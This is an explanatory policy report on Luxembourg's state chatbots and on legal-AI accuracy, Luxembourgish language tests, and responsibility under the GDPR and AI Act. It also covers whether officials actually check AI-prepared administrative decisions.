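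## Can citizens rely on a state chatbot for law and procedures?

Citizens can use a state chatbot to find the right page, but they shouldn't act on its answer before reading that page. The first of the promised public chatbots has been running on Guichet.lu, the State's portal for official procedures, since 6 July 2026. The government doesn't appear to have published an error rate for it. The legal chatbot for Legilux, where a mistake could harm users more, still has no public launch date.

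### What the public can use now

The Guichet.lu chatbot covers about 2,000 procedures. In the Luxembourg government's launch slides, *Manner sichen, einfach froen!* (2026), the Ministry for Digitalisation said it wanted to make searching easier and offer help around the clock. The portal's helpdesk had received 42,600 requests in 2026, or about 230 a day if that count runs from January to the launch.

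The chatbot searches only Guichet.lu and can't open personal files. It can therefore explain how to apply for a housing allowance, but not why a particular application is taking so long. An answer takes about 15 seconds because an automatic check runs first. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *Iwwer 2.000 Demarchë well disponibel* (2026), Obertin said this check makes sure the chatbot uses only information officially published on the portal. She expected some early problems and asked users to report them.

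Tageblatt's *Luxemburg erhält seinen ersten staatlichen Chatbot* (2026) counts the tool as part of AI4LUX and calls it the country's first state chatbot, but the National Library (BnL) introduced one in 2023. BnL's *Eluxemburgensia.lu receives new chatbot* describes a tool that uses OpenAI technology to answer questions about Luxembourg's history from old newspapers. A wrong answer about a tax deadline is more likely to cost someone money than a wrong answer about a strike in 1921.

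In March the government had promised a chatbot for its most visited websites. Guichet.lu is the only one it has presented so far.

The Legilux chatbot belongs to 4LM, the strategy's legal language project. The Luxembourg government's *4LM* describes a tool that gives citizens and companies "first guidance" in legal research and explains complex texts simply, without replacing a lawyer. Later, the project should translate legal texts and answer in several languages. It is also meant to help officials assess and draft bills in light of national and European law. An official might ask, for example, whether a draft on parental leave conflicts with an EU directive. Ministry lawyers and deputies would still read the bill and could catch mistakes, but any they missed could become law.

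4LM's design isn't public. The government's description doesn't specify the model, document collection, test results or dates. The project's name suggests a model trained specially on legal texts, but the chatbot could just as well be a general Mistral model that retrieves them. Retrieval is more likely, at least for part of the system, because a model's training doesn't cover the latest amendments to the law.

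### From a tenant's question to an answer

Suppose a tenant asks, "My landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. Is that allowed?" A reform in force since 1 August 2024 lowered the limit for residential leases from three months' rent to two.

The Italian project Chat-EUR-Lex has published the design of a chatbot for EU law, which shows how such a system would handle the question. Cherubini, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the accessibility of EU laws*, describe these stages:

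1. Before anyone asks anything, software collects the legal texts and cuts them into short passages. A program called an embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The same program turns the tenant's question into a list of numbers, and the software looks for the passages whose lists are closest. This way a question about a "deposit" can find a French passage about the "garantie locative", although they have no words in common.
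3. The software puts the closest passages and the question into a single text, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages, and gives it to the language model.
4. The model generates an answer, and the user sees it together with the passages it is based on. The tenant might read that the deposit may not exceed two months' rent, with a link to the article.

On Guichet.lu, the automatic check comes before the answer appears. If the tenant has asked in Portuguese, a machine also translates the answer.

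Retrieval makes the model less likely to invent rules, because it is given the actual text. It also lets the tenant check the answer, but each stage can still go wrong.

The search may find a repealed rule. The old and new articles on deposits have almost the same wording, so their lists of numbers are almost the same too, and the software can't determine from the meaning alone which one is in force. It needs a date attached to each passage. The problem is harder on Legilux because an amending law often contains only an instruction to replace certain words in an older law. The chatbot would need the consolidated version, which includes the changes, but Legilux states that its consolidated texts are for information and have no legal force.

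A missed exception is harder for the user to notice. For example, the beginning of the law on residential leases excludes second homes, but the rule on deposits comes later. If the search finds only the deposit rule, someone renting a weekend flat gets a confident but wrong answer with a genuine citation.

The model can also summarise the right passage badly. A landlord who has no claim for damage or unpaid rent must return half the deposit within a month of getting the keys back, but can keep the other half until the final bill for service charges. If the model shortened this to "Your landlord must return the deposit within a month", a tenant might demand money that isn't due yet.

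Translation can change the meaning of a correct answer. In German, "Kaution" is the money a tenant deposits. In French, "caution" can mean that money, but in law it also means a person who promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. If "caution" in this second sense is translated as "Kaution", a tenant who needs to provide a guarantor might think they owe more money.

Small error rates at each stage add up. If the search finds everything it needs 95% of the time, the model summarises it correctly 95% of the time and the translation is faithful 98% of the time, about 88% of answers will be right. The rates are illustrative and the 88% assumes independent errors, but the example shows why a good score for the model alone isn't enough to establish that the chatbot is reliable.

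Guichet.lu's automatic check should catch an answer with no basis in the portal's pages. As Obertin described it, the check wouldn't catch an answer faithfully based on an outdated page or on a page about the wrong procedure. For instance, the portal has a page about state help with financing a deposit, which doesn't help a tenant who wants to know the legal maximum for a deposit.

Links help only if people open them. The foreign ministry included a dead link from ChatGPT in its reply to parliament, and wouldn't tell Adami why nobody had checked it. A citizen in a hurry is unlikely to check links more carefully than a ministry answering deputies.

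### How often legal tools get it wrong

The best-known measurements come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University. In 2024 they put about 200 questions on American law to three commercial research tools that used retrieval, and to GPT-4, a general model without retrieval. Some questions contained a false assumption, and others depended on a recent change in the law. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

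Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their answers, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in about 33%, and GPT-4 in 43%. Retrieval therefore helped a lot, but it fell far short of the "hallucination-free" results some suppliers had advertised. Ask Practical Law AI also gave incomplete answers or none at all to more than 60% of the questions. A chatbot can make fewer mistakes by answering less, so an error rate means little without the share of questions that got a useful answer.

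These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models behind the tools are more than two years old, and the researchers chose many of their questions because they were difficult. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI found that three legal research tools and ChatGPT all scored between 74% and 78% on 200 American legal questions, while lawyers scored 69%. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the usefulness of the answer, so it can't be turned into an error rate. Today's leading models are considerably stronger than the ones Vals AI tested.

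That evidence doesn't show whether citizens can rely on Luxembourg's chatbot. Mistral's models are weaker than the leading ones, and the government hasn't said which model its public chatbot uses. The text that developers train on also contains far more American case law than Luxembourgish case law. A lawyer using a research tool will often recognise a strange answer, but a tenant probably won't.

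Chat-EUR-Lex is closer to what Legilux needs because it deals with legislation in two languages. Its first collection contained 19,062 EU acts in English and 18,164 in Italian, which the software split into about 371,000 passages. It covered only acts from 2014 to 2023 that were still in force, and left out corrigenda (official corrections of mistakes in published acts) and documents without a machine-readable version. Users might not notice these gaps. Someone who asked about a directive from 2008 could get an answer based on a newer act that merely mentions it.

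Cherubini and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave concise, accurate answers when the search had found suitable passages, and that the system matched human experts on simple questions. It did worse on questions that were very short or vague, or that required several documents. They gave no error rate because they were still building the test questions. They planned a first release to selected users for June 2024. The weaknesses they found matter for Luxembourg because people used to a search box type "deposit 3 months" rather than a full question, and a tenant's rights may depend on a law, a regulation and a court judgment together.

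They doubted that anyone could build a single answer key for marking legal questions automatically, because several readings of a law may be equally valid. That is true of disputed points, such as what counts as normal wear in a flat, but many questions to a government portal have one correct answer, such as a two-month limit.

*Open French Law RAG*, a Harvard study by Cargnelutti, Mukk and Queffelec, examined retrieval from French law across languages, mostly for questions on environmental law. Queffelec, a legal scholar, analysed the answers. Luxembourg would need legal scholars to analyse its chatbot's answers too, since its laws are in French and many people will ask about them in other languages.

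### Three governments that tried it earlier

The British Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat with about 1,000 invited users in late 2023. The tool used the pages of GOV.UK to answer questions, much as Luxembourg's new chatbot uses Guichet.lu. In January 2024 the service reported that nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But the answers weren't accurate enough for a government website, and a few contained hallucinations. Some users also dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK.

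The last finding is the most worrying for Luxembourg. People have good reason to trust the State's name at the top of the page, and that trust can weaken the effect of a warning under the answer. The British team kept the tool in testing, opened a second trial to up to 15,000 business users in November 2024, and planned to add it to the government's app.

France was more cautious with its assistant, Albert. From 2024, DINUM tested it with advisers in some France Services offices, where people can get help with procedures in person. Albert suggested an answer with its sources, and the adviser decided what to tell the visitor. An adviser who knows the procedure can catch a missed exception, a safeguard that the Guichet.lu chatbot lacks. DINUM doesn't seem to have published an error rate, so it is unclear how often advisers had to correct Albert's answers. The planned extension to the whole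 network doesn't appear to have happened. DINUM later offered Albert as a technical service on which administrations can build their own tools.

New York City, by contrast, released a public test version of its MyCity chatbot for business owners in October 2023. In March 2024 the journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Markup* that, according to the chatbot, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city. Lecher's questions weren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but a business owner might well ask them.

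New York added stronger warnings and left the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it unusable and said he would shut it down. The city had used Microsoft's technology, so choosing a large and experienced supplier did not prevent the problem. The city's own lawyers would very probably have found it before the launch if they had checked the chatbot's answers to a few hundred test questions.

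Guichet.lu's chatbot has some advantages over MyCity, because it uses newer technology and checks its answers before showing them. But even if only 5% of its answers were wrong, and people asked it as many questions as they had sent to the helpdesk, more than 2,000 people would get a wrong answer in about six months. Most would lose only a little time, but someone who missed an appeal deadline as a result could lose the case.

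### Questions in Luxembourgish, answers in French

Guichet.lu's *New feature* explains that the chatbot accepts questions in Luxembourgish but answers them in French for now. It replies in the same language to questions in French, German or English, the portal's own languages, and adds a machine translation for most other European languages. Obertin told RTL Lëtzebuerg that her ministry wasn't yet fully satisfied with the Luxembourgish version. Holding that version back was sensible and suggests that the ministry has tested the answers, though it hasn't published the results.

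French is also the safer language for legal content, because Luxembourg's laws are in French and only the French text is authoritative where a translation exists. But under the language law of 1984, officials should as far as possible answer a request in the language the citizen used, whether Luxembourgish, French or German. This rule may not cover questions typed into a chatbot, but a citizen who writes in Luxembourgish, the national language, and gets a reply in another will notice that a civil servant would have replied in Luxembourgish.

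In April 2025, the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) reported on 54 language models it had tested with the national language institute's official Luxembourgish exams. The exams range from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers. Many models could handle A1 and A2, but results fell sharply at B1 and B2, and only a handful of large models passed at the higher levels (LIST, 2025).

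*Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams* (Lothritz and Cabot, 2025) gives detailed results for 45 models on 630 questions about vocabulary, grammar, and understanding written texts and transcribed conversations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Mistral's main models and two of the strongest competitors.

| Model | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
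|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.3 | 92.3 | 81.6 | 88.4 | 77.1 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 92.3 | 83.7 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 82.5 |
| Le Chat | 42.3 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 52.7 | 41.9 | 32.0 |
| Mistral Nemo (12 billion) | 52.9 | 36.5 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 28.6 | 21.4 |
| Mistral 7B (7 billion) | 35.6 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 31.3 | 31.4 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large (123 billion) | 16.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
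| Mistral Small (22 billion) | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Le Chat, which a Luxembourg ministry was about to buy, scored poorly, averaging about 44% against 83% for Claude.

The very low scores need a different explanation. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing should have got a quarter or more of them right. Mistral Large got 4% at C2 and did worse than Mistral's own much smaller models. It probably failed to give its answers in the required form, since the researchers counted unclear answers as invalid. Lothritz and Cabot concluded that the exams were unsuitable for models of this size, many of which wrote headlines and short descriptions in Luxembourgish quite well. Le Chat may have had some of the same trouble, since it got only 39.5% of the true-or-false questions right and guessing would have got about 50%.

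All of these models are old, and Mistral has since released much stronger ones, so we can't judge a current Mistral model by the 2025 scores. The scores do show that a European supplier's models don't necessarily work well in a small European language. In the published version of the study, Lothritz, Cabot and Bernardy (2026) again found that large models such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1 typically scored high and smaller ones did badly.

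The State could itself improve an open-weight model, modestly and at low cost, by training it further on Luxembourgish. *LuxIT* (Valline, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 14 small models, including two from Mistral. The training data were 227,507 question-and-answer pairs, selected from those DeepSeek-R1 generated using RTL's news articles and the Luxembourgish Wikipedia. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the models' exam scores rose by 5.37 percentage points on average, and that 12 of the 14 improved.

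Their quality checks suggest that automatic tests of a chatbot can be too lenient. GPT-5-mini, the model they used as a judge, accepted about 93% of the generated pairs, but three native speakers would have kept only 69 of a sample of 100. The native speakers often disagreed with each other too, so a test in Luxembourgish needs clear marking rules as well as human markers.

### What an exam score can't show

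An exam score shows roughly how well a model can follow a text in Luxembourgish and choose the right words. A model with a very low score may misunderstand a citizen's question before the search begins, unless the score is low because the answers were badly formatted.

Many of the exam questions have little to do with that. One tests the correct form of "frozen" in a sentence about skating on ponds in winter. A model that gets the ending wrong can still correctly interpret a tenant's request to get a deposit back, especially if it will answer in French. Nor does an excellent score show that a model can correctly state the legal limit on deposits, which is two months' rent.

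Even for other language tasks, exam scores are only a rough guide. Across 45 models, Lothritz and Cabot found correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 between exam scores and the quality of the models' headlines and short descriptions, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the large models, exam scores barely predicted the grammar of the headlines. *Do Large Language Models Grasp the Grammar?* also found only a weak link between how well models translate Luxembourgish and how well they understand its grammar. So a fluent translation doesn't prove that the model has understood who must pay whom.

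The exams also don't test search. On Guichet.lu, the chatbot has to match a question in Luxembourgish to a passage in French, German or English, and the embedding model that does this may not be the model that generates the answer. *ltzGLUE*, by Plum, Körner and colleagues, presents a set of tests for encoder models, the family to which many embedding models belong. These tests are a better starting point for choosing the embedding model than an exam designed for language students.

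*Schwätzt AI Lëtzebuergesch?* (2025) reports that almost all the models in LIST's first round of tests got many of the same questions wrong and gave similar wrong answers. If Guichet.lu's automatic check relies on a second language model, that model may misread a Luxembourgish question in the same way as the first and let the mistake through, which is another reason to test the whole system.

### A test to publish before the Legilux launch

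The ministry already has good test material in the helpdesk's 42,600 requests. It could draw 300 at random, remove the personal details and keep the original wording, including spelling mistakes and questions of two or three words. For Legilux, it would need similar questions from libraries, legal advice centres and tenants' associations.

A random sample will contain few of the hardest cases, so the test also needs a second set of questions, written by experts to expose particular faults. These should cover rules that changed in the past year, exceptions in a distant article, and cases that need two laws. Some questions should rest on a false assumption, such as "How do I claim back the third month of my deposit?" from someone who paid only two. Others should have no answer in the collection, and the chatbot should pass these only if it replies that it has no answer.

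Translators would translate every question into French, German, English, Luxembourgish and Portuguese, the language of the country's largest foreign community. The results should appear separately for each language, because a good average could hide a bad result in Luxembourgish.

Two officials or lawyers who know the field would mark each answer independently. They would record whether it was correct, incomplete, wrong or a refusal, whether the cited passage supported it, and what would happen to someone who followed the advice. The report should count serious errors, such as a wrong appeal deadline, separately from minor ones, such as sending a user to the wrong form. The testers should also record whether the search found the right passages, because switching to a better model won't fix search failures.

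The random sample would therefore contain 1,500 answers. Two markers spending five minutes each on every answer would need 250 hours in total, or about six weeks of one person's work. If 15 of the 300 answers in a language were wrong, the measured error rate would be 5%, and the true rate would probably lie between about 3% and 8%. If none of the 300 contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1%, and the ministry would need a larger sample to show that it was lower.

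The same questions should go to the helpdesk and to volunteers using the site's ordinary search. Officials make mistakes too, and a chatbot that is wrong 4% of the time might still be an improvement if people searching alone are wrong 15% of the time.

The ministry should set the pass mark in advance and publish the questions, answers, marks, model version and date of the legal texts. It should keep a fresh set of questions secret for later rounds so that nobody can tune the system to them. It should also repeat the test after a change of model or a major legal reform, because either can make a chatbot that passed unreliable within months.

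## Who is responsible for a decision prepared with AI?

The authority that issues a decision answers to the citizen for it, whether or not AI helped to prepare it. Under a Luxembourg law of 1 September 1988, the State has to pay for damage caused when its services work badly, and the citizen doesn't need to prove which official was at fault. Within the administration, the AI charter makes the official who used the tool responsible for the text. It is therefore fairly clear who answers for a mistake, but much less certain that anyone will notice it in time.

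### What the charter requires and what it recommends

The Ministère de la Digitalisation's charter makes every user "pleinement responsable" (fully responsible) for the content they produce, even with AI's help. They must still check the result, above all for accuracy.

The rules on labelling are less strict. Under the charter, the use of AI in notes, administrative documents and online publications "mériterait" (would deserve) an explicit mention, especially if a high-risk system contributed to a decision. Public content generated entirely by AI would always deserve a clear label. The ministry recommends labelling internal documents when AI wrote substantial parts of them or when a label would be useful for transparency.

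The charter ends by requiring central administration officials to follow its instructions. But an official who leaves off a label can fairly argue that the instruction was only a recommendation. The charter sets no penalties of its own and assigns nobody to check compliance, though the ordinary disciplinary rules for civil servants still apply.

Much of what officials write with Le Chat will fall between the cases these rules cover. If the chatbot drafts a refusal letter and an official shortens it, the letter is no longer entirely AI-generated, so the strongest recommendation doesn't apply. The foreign ministry's June reply to parliament, which it researched with help from AI, is a similar case.

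RTL Lëtzebuerg reported in June 2026 that, under the charter, AI alone may not make decisions that directly affect citizens, and that a member of staff has to check them. The guidelines on the ministry's website don't include this rule. The nearest equivalents are the duty to check content and a principle of "human intervention and supervision", which is part of a governance structure that the ministry recommends. RTL may have seen another version or relied on an oral summary. The ministry could settle the matter by adding one sentence to the guidelines. Until it does, officials who read only the guidelines won't find the rule.

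The responsibility clause also suits a chatbot better than AI built into a procedure. An official who asks Le Chat for a draft is clearly its user, but it isn't obvious who the user is when software sorts applications before anyone arrives at work.

### The public register

The charter presents labels as a counterpart to a public register of the algorithms that public bodies use. Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Strengthens Digital Sovereignty, National Data Strategies* (2026) reports that the register is now online and is meant to make public administrations' use of AI transparent. Neither that article nor the report in Le Quotidien describes an entry, gives the number of entries or states whether Le Chat is listed.

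British government departments fill in a common template for such records, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They state what a tool is for, how its output affects decisions, what data it uses and how people can review or appeal the result. Luxembourg's register would need similar detail to be useful. Describing Le Chat as an office assistant would be accurate, but someone refused housing aid would also need to know whether the housing ministry had built an agent to assess applications.

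### When a human signature isn't enough

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made by a machine alone if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has explicitly consented. For a public authority, the relevant exception is usually authorisation by law. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human step in.

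Under guidelines the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a ministry can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official sign every decision. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

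The same reasoning could apply to a ministry. If a model at the CTIE recommended refusing certain applications and officials almost always agreed, an applicant could argue that the model had made the decision. The State would then need a law that allowed the model to decide. How well officials check the model's recommendations therefore affects whether a decision is lawful, as well as whether it is correct.

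A letter asking for a missing payslip probably falls outside Article 22, because it isn't yet a decision. A refusal for a missing payslip does have legal effects, even if the mistake happened weeks earlier, when software overlooked the document.

### Public benefits under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose in Annex III. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Act's introduction mentions housing assistance and support for people who have lost their jobs. Ordinary tax assessment isn't on the list, so these duties usually wouldn't apply to a tool that helps with a disputed tax bill, but the GDPR still would.

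The Ministry for Digitalisation has already supported a profiling project at ADEM, Luxembourg's national employment agency, to help staff assess which jobseekers need which measures and how much support. Whether this counts as deciding on access to an essential service depends on how ADEM uses the result.

An authority that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary training and power to oversee it. It must monitor how the system works, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in it.

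Systems on the list are exempt from most of the high-risk duties if they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare a human assessment, and don't profile people. The Act's introduction gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example, so the State's planned document sorting could be exempt, even in a benefits office. The provider must still document why the exemption applies, and national authorities can ask to see this documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept this duty but shortened the entry these systems need in an EU database.

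Checking for completeness is harder to classify. Confirming that a file contains three attachments is a narrow task, but judging whether a payslip proves enough income comes close to assessing eligibility.

Le Chat is a general tool, so it isn't high-risk merely because an official in a benefits office uses it. But if a ministry turns it into an agent that assesses applications for aid, the ministry can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. It would then take on duties that normally fall on the manufacturer, such as testing and technical documentation. Since officials can build agents themselves, one of them could make the ministry a provider without knowing it.

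### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

The AI Act makes the provider responsible for ensuring that people can tell they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious from the situation. The State can meet this duty easily on Guichet.lu, where it presents the tool as a chatbot. The duty doesn't cover a letter that an official drafted with Le Chat and then sent, because the citizen isn't talking to the chatbot. Only the charter's recommendations apply to such letters.

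The *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the July amendments postponed several dates but not this one.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 |
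| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for public benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due in August 2026. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were late. The grace period for older systems could matter more to citizens than the delay. If a ministry starts using a benefits system in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it has until August 2030 to comply, while a ministry that waits until January 2028 has to comply at once. This rewards authorities for installing systems early and then leaving them unchanged, even though the technology improves every few months.

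The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Employers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Luxembourg's courses probably satisfy the weaker duty.

### Who supervises the State

Under bill 8476, the data protection authority (CNPD) would be the default supervisor for the AI Act, including its rule on chatbots, as well as for the GDPR. The audiovisual regulator (ALIA) would oversee the marking of generated content and deepfakes. A separate judicial authority would supervise AI that courts use in deciding cases. The proposal was still a bill on 23 January 2026, according to parliament's file, *Projet de loi 8476* (Chambre des Députés, 2026).

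The CNPD may not have inspected every tool. The Luxembourg government (2024) wrote in its explanation of the bill that supervision would be ad hoc, and that the authorities wouldn't have to analyse all AI systems before their release. The CNPD may therefore look at a ministry's system only after a complaint, and people rarely complain about a system if they don't know it exists. Luxembourg's data protection law of 2018 also exempts the State and municipalities from the CNPD's fines, but the CNPD can still order a ministry to change or stop what it is doing.

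### Do officials catch the machine's mistakes?

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands on how people treat algorithmic advice. Participants decided which of several fictional teachers should lose a contract. They saw a predictive score for each teacher and other evidence that conflicted with the scores. Some were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and others that they came from human experts.

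In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the experts. The second, with 904, had the same result but showed a different bias. People followed a low score more readily when it fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the score came from the algorithm or the experts. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the officials were more alert because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm.

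These results are partly reassuring for Luxembourg, because they show that officials don't trust a machine more than an expert. But they don't show that officials check advice from either one well, and a short exercise about a few teachers takes much less patience than a queue of 200 files.

Records from real offices are less encouraging. From 2014, Polish employment offices used software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The software used answers to a short questionnaire, so it is hard to believe that it was right nearly every time. Poland later abolished the system. ADEM should publish how often its advisers disagree with its tool, since its project has a similar purpose.

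*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions, some with recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair and others with recommendations from one that discriminated. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so human oversight didn't correct its bias.

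Language models may make the problem worse because their mistakes come in fluent, plausible prose. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). For one task, they chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong unless the user noticed a detail in the interview notes. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received a short training session on using it.

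More recently, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. Each doctor received six written cases and advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct. The sample is small, and part of the gap may come from not having good advice in those three cases rather than from believing bad advice. Still, the training clearly didn't make the doctors immune to errors in the advice.

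The models in both trials are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes, but more accurate models don't necessarily make people better at checking them. In an earlier experiment with 181 recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those with a more accurate AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. This fits Mensch's remark to French deputies that people think less as the machine does more. An official who finds a mistake in one draft out of five hundred will probably read less carefully than one who finds a mistake in one out of five.

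Most of these studies didn't involve civil servants, and none involved Luxembourg's tools. Officials who must defend a decision before a tribunal may take more care than volunteers in an experiment. But they have less time per file, and agreeing with the software is usually the quickest way to get through the files.

### The file that nobody reads

If AI sorts documents and checks whether applications are complete, as planned, it will also determine which files an official reads carefully, so some of its mistakes will get less scrutiny than others.

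Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications for housing aid, of which 8,000 are complete. The software marks as incomplete 95% of the applications that are incomplete, but also 3% of those that are complete. These rates are invented, but they would be respectable for such a system.

The software then marks 100 incomplete files as complete. An official reads each of these before deciding on the aid, and will probably notice that something is missing. But the software also marks 240 complete files as incomplete, along with 1,900 that really are incomplete. These files only lead to a standard letter asking for a document, so officials have little reason to open the attachments. About 89% of the "incomplete" marks are correct, which is enough to persuade a busy official that checking them is a waste of time.

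Many of the 240 applicants will send the payslip again and lose a few weeks. Others may not understand the letter, or may assume it is a mistake because they have already sent everything. If the office then closes the file, it will record that the applicant failed to respond. The official who signs the refusal may read the file carefully and still miss the original error, because the file now contains an unanswered letter.

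The applicant can contest the refusal before the administrative tribunal. But the people most likely to miss the letter, such as those who are ill or don't read French well, are also less likely to go to court.

The office could prevent much of this by having an official open the attachments before any letter goes out. It would also help if the official had to record what was missing before seeing the software's result. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system made them think first, for example by deciding before they saw the advice. Participants also liked these designs least. Officials would probably dislike them too, because they take up some of the time the software was meant to save.

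A cheaper option is to change the letter so that it lists the documents the office has received, states that software did the first check, and gives a telephone number for applicants who think there is a mistake. The charter doesn't require this, but the change would let applicants, who know their own files well, check the result too.

### What would show that the checks are real

A signature on a decision doesn't prove that the official checked it. To show that, the CTIE would have to log what the software suggested, what the official decided, whether they opened the documents, and how long they took, since someone who approves a twelve-page file after four seconds hasn't read it.

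If officials change 1% of the software's suggestions, the software may be very good or the officials may be inattentive. To find out which, the office can have experienced colleagues assess a few hundred randomly drawn files, including some marked as incomplete, without seeing the software's result. If they found that 6% of its suggestions were wrong, officials who changed only 1% would have missed at least five out of six mistakes.

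The office could also test the checks directly by adding files with known mistakes to the normal queue, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto luggage scans. For example, it could add 100 made-up applications that contain a payslip but are marked "payslip missing". Staff and their unions should know that these tests take place, but not which files are tests. The office should use the results to judge the procedure rather than to punish individuals.

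The register would be a good place to publish the results for each procedure, along with the number of decisions that officials or courts later overturned. If officials catch 90 out of 100 planted mistakes, the human check works. If they catch 30, the office should give them more time per file or stop using the software for that procedure until they catch more.
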